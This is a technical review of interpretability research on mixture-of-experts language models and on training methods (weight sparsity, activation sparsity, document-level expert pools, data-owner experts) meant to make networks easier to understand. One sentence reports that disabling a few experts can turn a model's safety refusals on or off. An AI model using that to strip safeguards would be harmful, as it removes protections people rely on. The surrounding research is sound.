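Probes on experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while probes on dense layers usually needed more. This advantage held for all four groups of concepts. It also held when comparing OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B, two closely related open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Both have about 7 billion parameters, so a larger total size can't explain why OLMoE did better, and OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of them per token. Among the mixture-of-experts models, scores were higher in those that used a smaller share of their experts for each token.

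However, the two kinds of model did not get the same number of chances. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of a dense model, but the best expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from, while OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, or 1,024 candidates. If every probe's score contained a random error of about 0.03, the best of 32 equally good probes would score about 0.06 too high, and the best of 1,024 about 0.10 too high. Models with sparser routing also offer more candidates:

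| Model | Share of experts used per token | Experts × layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 9% | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6% | 3,055 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 6,144 |

The trend with routing sparsity could therefore partly reflect a search over more candidates. Herbst and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of what each design can represent cleanly, and picking the best candidate is a reasonable way to look for it. But OLMoE's experts have about a million neurons, and the best neuron for each of 58 concepts reveals little about the rest.

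Herbst and colleagues also probed each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, because they wanted to study how an expert represents what it receives. But a neuron that detects superscripts perfectly within one expert will miss the superscripts that go to other experts. A fairer comparison would choose the expert on one sample of text, score it on another, and count its neurons as inactive on tokens it never received.

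### Naming what an expert does

To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues searched 2 million tokens of varied text for the passages where each expert changed the residual stream most. They measured the change by $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, the router's weight for the expert times the length of the expert's output vector. For each expert, they gave a language model 20 of the top 40 passages, along with the words the expert promoted most strongly in them, and had it write a one-sentence label. To score the label, they had a language model use it to distinguish ten more of the top passages from ten passages on which other experts in the layer were active.

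Most experts in the OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen layers that Herbst and colleagues tested scored above 0.8. The labels include chemical suffixes such as "-amine", patent and court citations, the closing of LaTeX environments and the rules of role-playing games. The researchers conclude that experts mostly specialize in narrow tasks, seldom covering a subject as broad as biology but doing more than reacting to particular tokens.

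Some labels failed because they were too narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes verbs after words such as "can" and "to". The labelling model based its label on a few striking examples, such as "defeat" and "prevail", and described the expert as predicting verbs of achievement. Using this label, the scorer made no false identifications but found only one in ten of the right passages, for an F1 of 0.18.

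Each label is also based on a tiny sample of the text its expert processes. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token, so an average expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, spread across nearly all of the 62,500 passages, but its label describes only its 40 strongest passages.

Herbst and colleagues then checked whether the labels predict an expert's effect on new text. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, a language model used only the label to write sentences with a trigger word, on which the expert should become active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The researchers ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target's score. In most of the sentences, the expert whose label was used came first or among the top eight. On sentences written for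 other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

The labels did predict the router's choices here, since it consistently selected the experts on their own sentences. The other figures are weaker evidence. Only eight experts run on a token and the rest contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will rank in the top eight. An average OLMoE expert also isn't selected for seven tokens in eight, so we would expect it to be absent from other experts' sentences anyway. Herbst and colleagues measured contributions without removing any experts, so they didn't test whether the model depends on them.

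Herbst and colleagues also grouped the vocabulary into clusters, using from 10 to 5,000 of them, and compared the words that each expert promotes with those that its whole layer promotes. In OLMoE's late layers, experts differed most from their layer when the clusters were smallest. The researchers take this as strong support for the claim that experts perform narrow tasks. But smaller clusters almost always increase this kind of difference, because they reveal differences that cancel out within a broad cluster, so an expert on biology in general could produce the same pattern.

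### Routing and geometry

Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router. It computes each expert's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's vector, so we can write it as a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. Similar vectors must then receive similar scores. For the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two tokens,

$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi_r \rVert \, \lVert \Pi_r (h_i - h_j) \rVert + \lVert P(I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

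where $\Pi_r$ keeps only the $r$ directions along which the model's vectors vary most, and $I - \Pi_r$ keeps the others. The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of scores. The first term on the right is the distance between their vectors along the main directions, times the most that the router can stretch such a distance. The second term is what the remaining directions add, which is usually small. If the router stretches distances at most twofold, two vectors that are 0.1 apart along the main directions get lists of scores at most 0.2 apart, plus that remainder.

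Small differences can still change which experts run. When the researchers kept only 1,200 of the 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for over 40% of tokens.

The bound helps explain why text on different subjects reaches different experts, since the model already represents it differently. It doesn't show that experts lack specialities, because it would also hold in a model with one expert for medicine and another for law. Nor does it imply that different vectors must receive different scores. In five models, Xi Wang and colleagues found that very different vectors sometimes received similar scores.

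Their stronger evidence is about whether people can interpret the resulting patterns. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition math problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts, stopping once the list accounted for 80% of the processing. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 40 experts that share 30 overlap by 30/50, or 60%.

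Solutions to the same problem by different writers overlapped by about 60% in the experts they used, no more than solutions to different problems by the same writer. The way a solution is written evidently affects routing about as much as the problem does. But all the texts were mathematics, so the result isn't evidence against an expert that handles mathematics in general, or one that handles closing brackets.

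Routing also depends on context and depth. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the word "apple" goes to many of the same experts in everyday text as in code, but in later layers it increasingly goes to different ones. But while the model is processing a prompt, the last layers use almost the same experts for a difficult exam question as for a history of Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%. Once the model begins to answer, its use of experts differs more between prompts, and the removed experts matter much more.

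Xi Wang and colleagues suspect that the last layers are preparing the opening of the answer, which is nearly the same for every prompt. They found no comparable collapse in a version of ERNIE that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. The collapse may therefore be specific to gpt-oss, but anyone who labelled that model's late experts from prompts alone would probably mislabel them.

### Unrelated topics in one expert

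Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. These topics might be related, such as anatomy and diseases, or unrelated. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that an expert's topics are usually unrelated, and call this superposed specialisation because it resembles the superposition of features in neurons. They give two reasons to expect it.

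One is interference between features. An expert for both anatomy and diseases would often have to process the two together, and their features would interfere. Spices and C++ preprocessor commands rarely occur together, so an expert can use the same neurons for both with little confusion. Lasy and colleagues found an expert in gpt-oss-20b that responds to both.

The other is load balancing. As *EMO* also points out, a load-balancing penalty calculated over only a few documents at a time spreads each subject across many experts, so each expert ends up with a mixture of subjects. Xi Wang and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that the penalty pushes the router's choices not to depend on whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, which in a small batch could include the subject. They found signs of this in gpt-oss, which was trained with the penalty, but not in two models trained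 without it.

This second reason may not apply to every model. OLMoE's developers trained it on batches of 4 million tokens, enough for thousands of documents, so the reason applies to OLMoE only if they calculated the penalty over much smaller portions of each batch.

To test their hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. Features chosen at random would fall into about

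$$50 \times (1 - 0.98^{20}) \approx 16.6$$

The averages were 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer. These figures are roughly a third of the way from chance to a single subject. Experts are more coherent than random collections of features, but most are far from having one subject.

Lasy and colleagues' method probably makes the experts look more disordered than they are. They assigned each feature to at most one expert, so if two experts had the same speciality, its features were divided between them and other features filled the rest of their lists. They also counted marginal features as much as dominant ones. And they grouped features by what their descriptions mean, so an expert that only closes brackets could have features in three clusters if it does so in LaTeX, Python and legal citations.

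Their own labelling method shows a language model examples of 45 features for each expert, including cases where a feature was active but the router chose other experts. The model then writes a description of the expert, which can list several unrelated uses. A scorer uses this description to judge whether passages contain tokens that went to the expert. On gpt-oss-20b the average F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of the 100 tokens the expert processed most often. On OLMoE the figures were 0.60 and 0.34. In a small check, people agreed with the scorer about as often as they agreed with each other.

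These are the most accurate descriptions so far of when experts run, but they still produce many errors. They are also much longer than Herbst's one-sentence labels, and they require a sparse autoencoder for every layer.

### A shared core of experts

Some experts seem to serve every subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Yan Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ranked the experts of three models by the average weight the router gave them on exam questions from nine fields. For each field, they listed as many top experts as the model uses per token (eight in OLMoE). OLMoE's lists for different fields overlapped by 87% on average. Two lists of eight that differ by one expert share seven of their nine distinct experts, an overlap of 78%, so the lists were typically identical or differed by one expert.

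Yan Wang and colleagues call the stable core of this group a "standing committee". They found one even in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which already has two shared experts. When they inspected the experts, the committee's members mostly handled syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts handled knowledge of particular fields.

By default, though, they recorded routing at only the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions often end in the same way whatever their subject, so routing may look more uniform there than it is over whole documents. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* provides separate evidence that format matters. It compares the most important neurons for multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same kind of content and finds an overlap of only 35%, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format.

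That work examines the neurons inside the experts of six models, using mathematical, medical, chat, code and Chinese text. The researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to the output and took the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Neurons that were important for only one kind of text were concentrated in a minority of experts, and the router used those experts more on that kind of text. In OLMoE, their share of the routing was 13.5 percentage points higher on that kind of text than on others. The link between an expert's neurons and its routing weakened but did not disappear when the researchers corrected for how often the router used each expert.

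So the subject of a text affects which experts process it, but the same experts also contain neurons for other subjects. This would explain why some researchers find experts with a clear preference for a subject and others find no clear boundaries. It is also a reason to describe the model at a finer scale than the expert, because the part of the model that deals with a subject appears to be a set of neurons spread over several experts.

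### One model, several verdicts

Most of these studies include OLMoE, so differences between models can't explain why they disagree.

| Study | What it measured in OLMoE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Labels, tested on the passages where an expert contributes most | Most F1 scores above 0.8 |
| Lasy and colleagues | Labels from Herbst's method, tested on a wider range of routed tokens | Average F1 of 0.31 |
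| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict when an expert runs | 20 features in 10.8 clusters |
| Yan Wang and colleagues | Router weights at the last token of exam questions | 87% overlap between fields |
| *Beyond Expert Boundaries* | Neurons' contributions over whole documents | Experts favoured on their own subject by 13.5 points |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare because Lasy and colleagues reran Herbst's labelling method. On OLMoE, the method scored lower on average than the simple token list, and 19% of its labels scored zero.

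Part of the drop comes from the different mix of test passages. Herbst and colleagues tested each label on ten positive and ten negative passages. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative ones, which is closer to how rarely an expert runs. Consider a label that fits 80% of the positive passages and 20% of the negative ones. With ten of each, its F1 is 0.80. With 15 and 85, it fits 12 positive passages and 17 negative ones, and its F1 falls to 0.55. Answering yes for every passage would score 0.67 on the first test and 0.26 on the second. Lasy and colleagues' scorer was also stricter about what counts as a match.

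The choice of passages probably explains much of the rest. Out of 250,000 tokens, an expert might contribute strongly on 500, where it closes a LaTeX bracket, and make small, varied contributions on the others. The label "closes LaTeX brackets", based on the passages where it contributes most, would be correct but nearly useless for predicting when the router selects the expert.

The router's choice of experts is also a poor guide to their importance. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMoE that switched off a token's most heavily weighted experts in one layer at a time. With seven of the token's eight chosen experts off, the median rise in error stayed below 0.02 nats in every layer tested, equivalent to a fall of less than 2% in the probability of the right token. But in the last layer, the error rose by at least 2.6 nats for the worst-affected 5% of tokens,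 which cuts that probability to about a fourteenth or less. Most of a router's choices in a layer may therefore matter little on their own, while a few matter a great deal. *What Gets Activated* (2026) draws a related distinction between "domain experts", which specialise in a subject, and "driver experts", which change the output most when researchers alter their routing weights.

If this pattern is general, Lasy and colleagues mostly describe selections that make little difference, because they don't weight tokens by the expert's effect. Herbst's labels may describe the selections that matter, but nobody has shown that the model depends on an expert in the passages where the expert's output is largest, and a large output can have little effect on later layers.

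### A test that would separate the readings

The geometric account is compatible with either of the others, since similar vectors would receive similar scores whether experts have one job or many. But Herbst's and Lasy's accounts make different predictions about what experts write to the residual stream. To test them, researchers could take an OLMoE expert whose features fall into ten unrelated clusters and randomly sample tokens from all those the router sends it. If the expert has one task, its outputs should be similar across clusters, for example by promoting a closing bracket in LaTeX, Python and law alike. If it has several unrelated jobs, its outputs should be similar only within each cluster. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing.

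The researchers would then have to write down a description of the expert, remove the expert while the model runs on new text, and check whether performance drops where the description predicts. They should choose the control carefully and pick experts at random, because the best-scoring ones are likely to look better than they are.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied a small model that they had built with 1,024 experts in each layer, each of which reads one direction and writes one. When they removed an expert associated with places, the probability of geographical words fell by 23%, whereas removing a random expert had no effect. But a random expert is usually inactive, so removing it usually can't change anything. A better control would be to remove another expert that the router selected for the same token.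 Even with experts this simple, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15% to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) studies larger models, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others to find the experts that hold a particular fact. Switching off those experts disrupted the answer significantly more often than switching off random ones, though far from always. Experts chosen for a different question did only slightly more damage than random ones, so the method wasn't just finding experts that matter for everything. These results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not what else it does. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about similar results, such as others' finding that disabling a few experts can turn a model's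 safety refusals on or off.

The same experiment could test whether a standing committee exists. If it does, removing its members should harm performance about equally in all fields, while removing a less-used expert should harm it mainly in one field.

The results might well be mixed. If a label covers 5% of an expert's tokens, but those tokens account for 60% of the damage from removing the expert, the label describes the expert's main function well. An engineer who wanted to improve how the model writes LaTeX could rely on it, but someone looking for a rare dangerous behaviour could not, because that behaviour might be in the other 40%.

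## Can understandable structure be trained in, and at what cost?

Researchers who study a finished network have to work with whatever structure training produced. Some researchers now change the training so that the network's small parts or its modules are easier to understand. We can judge each attempt by what becomes easier to understand and by any loss of performance or extra computing power it requires.

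Daniel Filan, who hoped that developers could train networks to be easier to inspect, began with ordinary dense networks. In 2021, he and his colleagues measured how far such networks already divide into clusters. They treated the size of each weight as the strength of a link between neurons, and looked for groups with strong links inside and weak links outside. Their measure adds up, over the groups, the share of each group's link strength that leads out of it:

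$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{W(X_i,\ \text{other groups})}{W(X_i,\ \text{all neurons})}$$

Suppose a network has two groups of neurons, each with a total link strength of 50, of which 10 goes to the other group. The n-cut is 10/50 + 10/50 = 0.4, while a random split into halves would give about 1. Trained networks usually clustered better than untrained ones, and often better than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The team also found ways to increase clustering during training with little loss of accuracy. But a tightly linked group of neurons may not have a function that a person could describe.

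### Setting most weights to zero

A neuron in a dense model can read from every number in the residual stream, which makes it easy for the model to spread one concept over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this harder by forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at any time.

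They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To isolate the circuit for each task, they used pruning, a search for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. The set had to reach an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 86%. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found the same way in a dense model that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit from the otherwise intact model severely damaged its performance on the task.

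One task is to close text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron early in the model detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The whole circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. Its main components have only 41 connections in total, including those nine, so Gao and colleagues hope that people could find such circuits by reading the weights, without choosing a task first.

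A more complicated circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and treating a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, while one in ten tokens gives 0.1, so the model should be prone to mistaking a long nested list for a flat one. The intact model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation in terms of small parts thus predicted behaviour on new inputs, even in models that had not been made sparse.

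Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. Most of an AI chip's speed comes from hardware that multiplies solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, this hardware performs about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A sparse model usually can't use the faster hardware because its zeros are scattered. Better engineering could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues doubt that models of this kind will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

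Size is also a problem, because the researchers could not get past tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits understandable. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights did make it both more capable and easier to interpret, so the trade-off between the two can improve. They would like to build a series of interpretable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in larger models.

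Another way around this drawback is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a set of "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention and feed-forward layer. They trained the pair to predict text well even when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test on a different Python task had a weaker effect. These are two simple tasks in a four-layer model, so it is too early to say whether a bridge could explain anything complicated.

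### Do the small circuits describe the model?

The figure of 16 depends on the search that isolates the circuits, and that search can mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on short stories in English. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, clearly on two of three tasks. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs an absurd task, predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten parts. By deleting selected parts, the search had apparently built a computation that the model doesn't perform.

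Drori also tested sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". During the search, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. If both names are male, only the first method works. With two male names, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but the search often returned a circuit that chose the wrong one.

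Drori blames the search, not sparse training. Drori's version also set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen the same problem in that method. If a search can delete many parts completely, it can choose deletions whose effects cancel out. The commenter suggests deleting random or deliberately damaging combinations of parts, as parameter decomposition does. These concerns don't apply to the mistake with long lists, because the researchers confirmed it in the whole model.

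In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

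Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.0010. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies cuts the rise to 0.0002, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply cuts the rise to 0.0009, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so the rule scores 0.8 and passes their threshold of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically, because a rule that always applies would otherwise score well.

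They then repeated the test on ten new samples of text. The rules held up for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in a model from Gao's team. In two models with the same design, trained on the same stories, the rules held up for 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. This is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights in sparse models still have no short description that passes. Each rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

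### Making few neurons active

Training can also limit a model's activations without constraining its weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active could pass on a signal for any token. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to guess which new passages would activate that neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 67% for those in a dense model with as many neurons. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

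Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a layer about 2.3 times as wide makes up for reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight. That figure compares sparse models with each other. The dense model with the same error had only an eighth as many neurons, so full sparsity required closer to eight times the width. This overhead is still far smaller than that of sparse weights, at least in a model this small.

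They also found circuits for individual predictions, with a median of 12 neurons. But they did so by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's warning applies here too.

Such a model can be useful even if nobody deploys it, because researchers know its real units and can check whether their tools recover them. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer. On average, the closest match to a true neuron's output direction had a similarity of 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder, where 1 is a perfect match. When they trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons, much as the theory of superposition predicts.

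Reducing superposition in one part of a network can shift it to another. An earlier activation function, the softmax linear unit, made more neurons respond to single concepts, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says its main weakness is that superposition reappears through a later normalisation step. The review also describes a less demanding method for attention, in which researchers fine-tune an existing language model until each head attends only to specific tokens. The model's performance stays close to the original.

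### One pool of experts per document

Researchers who explain networks from their modules can start from the mixture-of-experts architecture, which companies already use. Herbst and colleagues argued that ordinary experts already perform tasks a person can name, but processing a subject such as medicine still involves experts throughout the model. Wang and colleagues designed EMO, released in May 2026, so that groups of experts would form around subjects. To avoid labeling the training data by subject, they relied on the tokens of one document usually being about the same thing.

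For each document, training works as follows:

1. The router computes its usual probabilities for every token, and the method averages them over the document.
2. The experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
3. Every token must choose its experts from the pool. The method sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one.

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and the pool holds two. A short medical text contains three tokens:

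| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| dose | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. An ordinary router would send "the" to expert 4, perhaps along with every other "the" in the training data. Under EMO's rule, the router can send "the" only to expert 1 or 2. Their rescaled probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33, so "the" goes to expert 1, along with "fever".

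Wang and colleagues choose the pool size at random for each document, between eight, the number of experts each token uses, and all 128. They vary it because, in early tests, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts adapted to that size and did better on exam questions with 32 experts than with all 128.

Wang and colleagues also had to change the load-balancing penalty. The usual penalty pushes each document's tokens to spread over many experts, which worked against the pools and made training unstable. They instead compute the penalty from expert use counted across many documents. Different documents then have to use different experts, but the tokens of a single document can stay within its pool.

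The researchers trained EMO and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. Each has 14 billion parameters, with 1 billion active per token. To make a smaller model for physics, for example, they ranked the experts by how much the router favoured them on some physics questions, kept the top ones in each layer and deleted the rest. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on subject exams, and with 12.5% it lost about 3. The ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. One prompt containing a few worked examples was enough to choose good experts.

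With all its experts, EMO did slightly worse than the ordinary model on most tests:

| Test | Ordinary model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues call this matching the ordinary model. That description fits the exam results but overstates those on GSM8K, where EMO solved about a seventh fewer problems. The small subsets are also weak on questions that don't belong to a specific subject. On the exams' miscellaneous category, they did worse than models of the same size that the researchers had trained from scratch. The averages leave this category out because it doesn't test a specific domain.

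Developers might be able to get some of the benefit without training a new model from scratch. Wang and colleagues took an ordinary model and used document pools only for a final 50 billion tokens, about 5% of its training. When limited to 12.5% of its experts, this model lost about 7 points on MMLU, compared with 3 for EMO.

### Usable subsets and understood subsets

EMO's subsets can work alone, but nobody has yet explained how they work. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that the router favoured, and had an AI system name the groups. EMO's groups had names such as "US politics and elections", while the ordinary model's had names such as "prepositions". In their example, nearly every token of a health article falls into EMO's health group. The names describe the text that goes into a set of experts, not what the experts compute. One expert may also belong to the subsets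 for several subjects.

EMO reduces the number of possible expert combinations. A layer that chooses 8 of 16 experts has 12,870 possible sets, compared with about 1.4 trillion for 8 of 128. A researcher studying how a model answers physics questions could start with the subset of experts and ignore most of the feed-forward parameters, though not the attention layers.

Keeping a subset of experts also tests only whether that subset is sufficient. Even if the model can answer physics questions with the physics experts alone, the other experts may still contain a lot of physics knowledge. A developer who wants to remove dangerous biological knowledge needs to delete the biology experts and check that the rest of the model can't do biology. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, switching off experts on risky subjects in this way and watching for suspicious activity, such as a mathematics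 question that activates experts on creative writing.

### Experts with one concept or one source of data

Other designs try to make the experts themselves simpler. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this on image classification. With 32 experts, one handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number rose to 1,024, experts increasingly handled a single class of image. The paper measured this by removing experts and recording which classes lost accuracy.

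In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to make the neurons inside the experts easier to understand. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU neurons, which are often exactly zero, and a router that favours experts it estimates will have the fewest active neurons. They trained small models on written chess games and tested how well each model's neurons reveal the position on the board. MoE-X scored 0.84, an ordinary mixture of experts 0.73 and a dense model 0.61. Nearly all the improvement over the ordinary mixture came from the ReLU neurons, since adding the new router raised the score only from 0.83 to 0.84.

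On ordinary text, the smaller MoE-X had about 6% worse perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) than a standard mixture of experts, while the larger one had about 4% better perplexity. Any loss in performance is therefore small at this scale.

The same chess test included Monet, a rival design from 2024 meant to give each expert a single concept. Its two versions scored 0.53 and 0.48, below even the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's many experts can't act independently because they are built from shared pieces. The result shows that a design intended to be interpretable may not be, though a competitor's test on small chess models isn't enough to dismiss Monet.

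Developers can also decide in advance what each expert learns. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each owner of a dataset trains an expert on that data alone, beside a frozen copy of a shared public model. Because all the experts are trained to work with the same frozen model, they can later run together. A four-expert version scored 46.7 on average, but 38.8 without the shared frozen model in training. A little extra training for the router raised the score from 46.7 to 47.8. A conventional mixture scored 46.3 with the same computation, and 51.5 when trained on all the data together, which took twice as much computation.

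Shi and colleagues then deleted the news expert from a larger version. The model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. Because no other expert had trained on that collection of news articles, deleting the expert removes everything the model learned from it. Deleting an expert from EMO doesn't guarantee this, because any of its experts may have trained on documents about any subject. But we know only where the news expert's knowledge came from, and the public model's general knowledge may cover some of the same events.

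Gradient routing does something similar inside a single network. Training normally lets every example adjust all the weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to multiply the adjustments by a mask that depends on the example, with 1 where learning is allowed and 0 where it is blocked. A developer could mark documents about viruses, for instance, and let them change only 50 chosen neurons. The method suits either camp, because the chosen region can be a few neurons or a large module. Someone has to label the documents, though, and the rest of the network could still learn the same facts from an unlabelled document about viruses.

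### Comparing the costs

| Work | What becomes easier | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Tracing circuits, which are about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Describing neurons (87% accuracy against 61%) | Eight times as many neurons for the same error |
| Yang and colleagues | Reading a chess position from neurons (0.84 against 0.73) | Between 6% worse and 4% better perplexity |
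| Wang and colleagues | Running one subject on an eighth of the experts | Up to 1.9 points on the full model |
| Shi and colleagues | Removing what a model learned from one source | 3.7 points against training on all the data together |

Comparing EMO's loss in points with a multiple of computation requires a rough conversion. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary model's score on GSM8K rose from 5.2 to 13.9 between 130 billion and a trillion training tokens, or about 3 points for each doubling of the data. At that rate, EMO's shortfall of 1.9 points equals about two-thirds of a doubling, so EMO might need roughly one and a half times the training to catch up. The tests with written answers give almost the same figure, and EMO has no shortfall on MMLU. If gains slow down as training continues, the true figure would be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to approach 100.

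The larger sum would let researchers follow how a model closes a quotation and predict when it will miscount brackets, while the smaller would let them learn which experts the model needs for a given subject.

Combining a division into experts with sparsity inside them might be more efficient than sparse weights alone and explain more than EMO does. Gao and colleagues are interested in mixture-of-experts models with sparse weights inside the experts. They expect the division into experts to help keep computations separate, because no token uses every weight. Korznikov and colleagues need extra width for their sparse activations, and they note that mixtures of experts already make feed-forward layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in computation. MoE-X is the closest existing attempt, with sparse activations inside its experts, but its largest version uses only 555 million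 parameters per token and its training does not group the experts by subject.

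## When can a coarse description replace a fine one?

Advocates of every scale of explanation agree that a network's behaviour follows from its weights, but they disagree about whether anyone can work it out from the smallest parts. Physicists had a similar argument decades earlier. In *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys a few simple laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them. He thought each level of complexity needs its own concepts, so chemistry is more than applied particle physics.

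One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average it has no top or bottom. A sugar molecule is too large to flip like this and stays left-handed or right-handed, although the underlying laws barely distinguish the two. A physicist could derive this from the laws, but probably wouldn't think to look for handedness without having seen it first.

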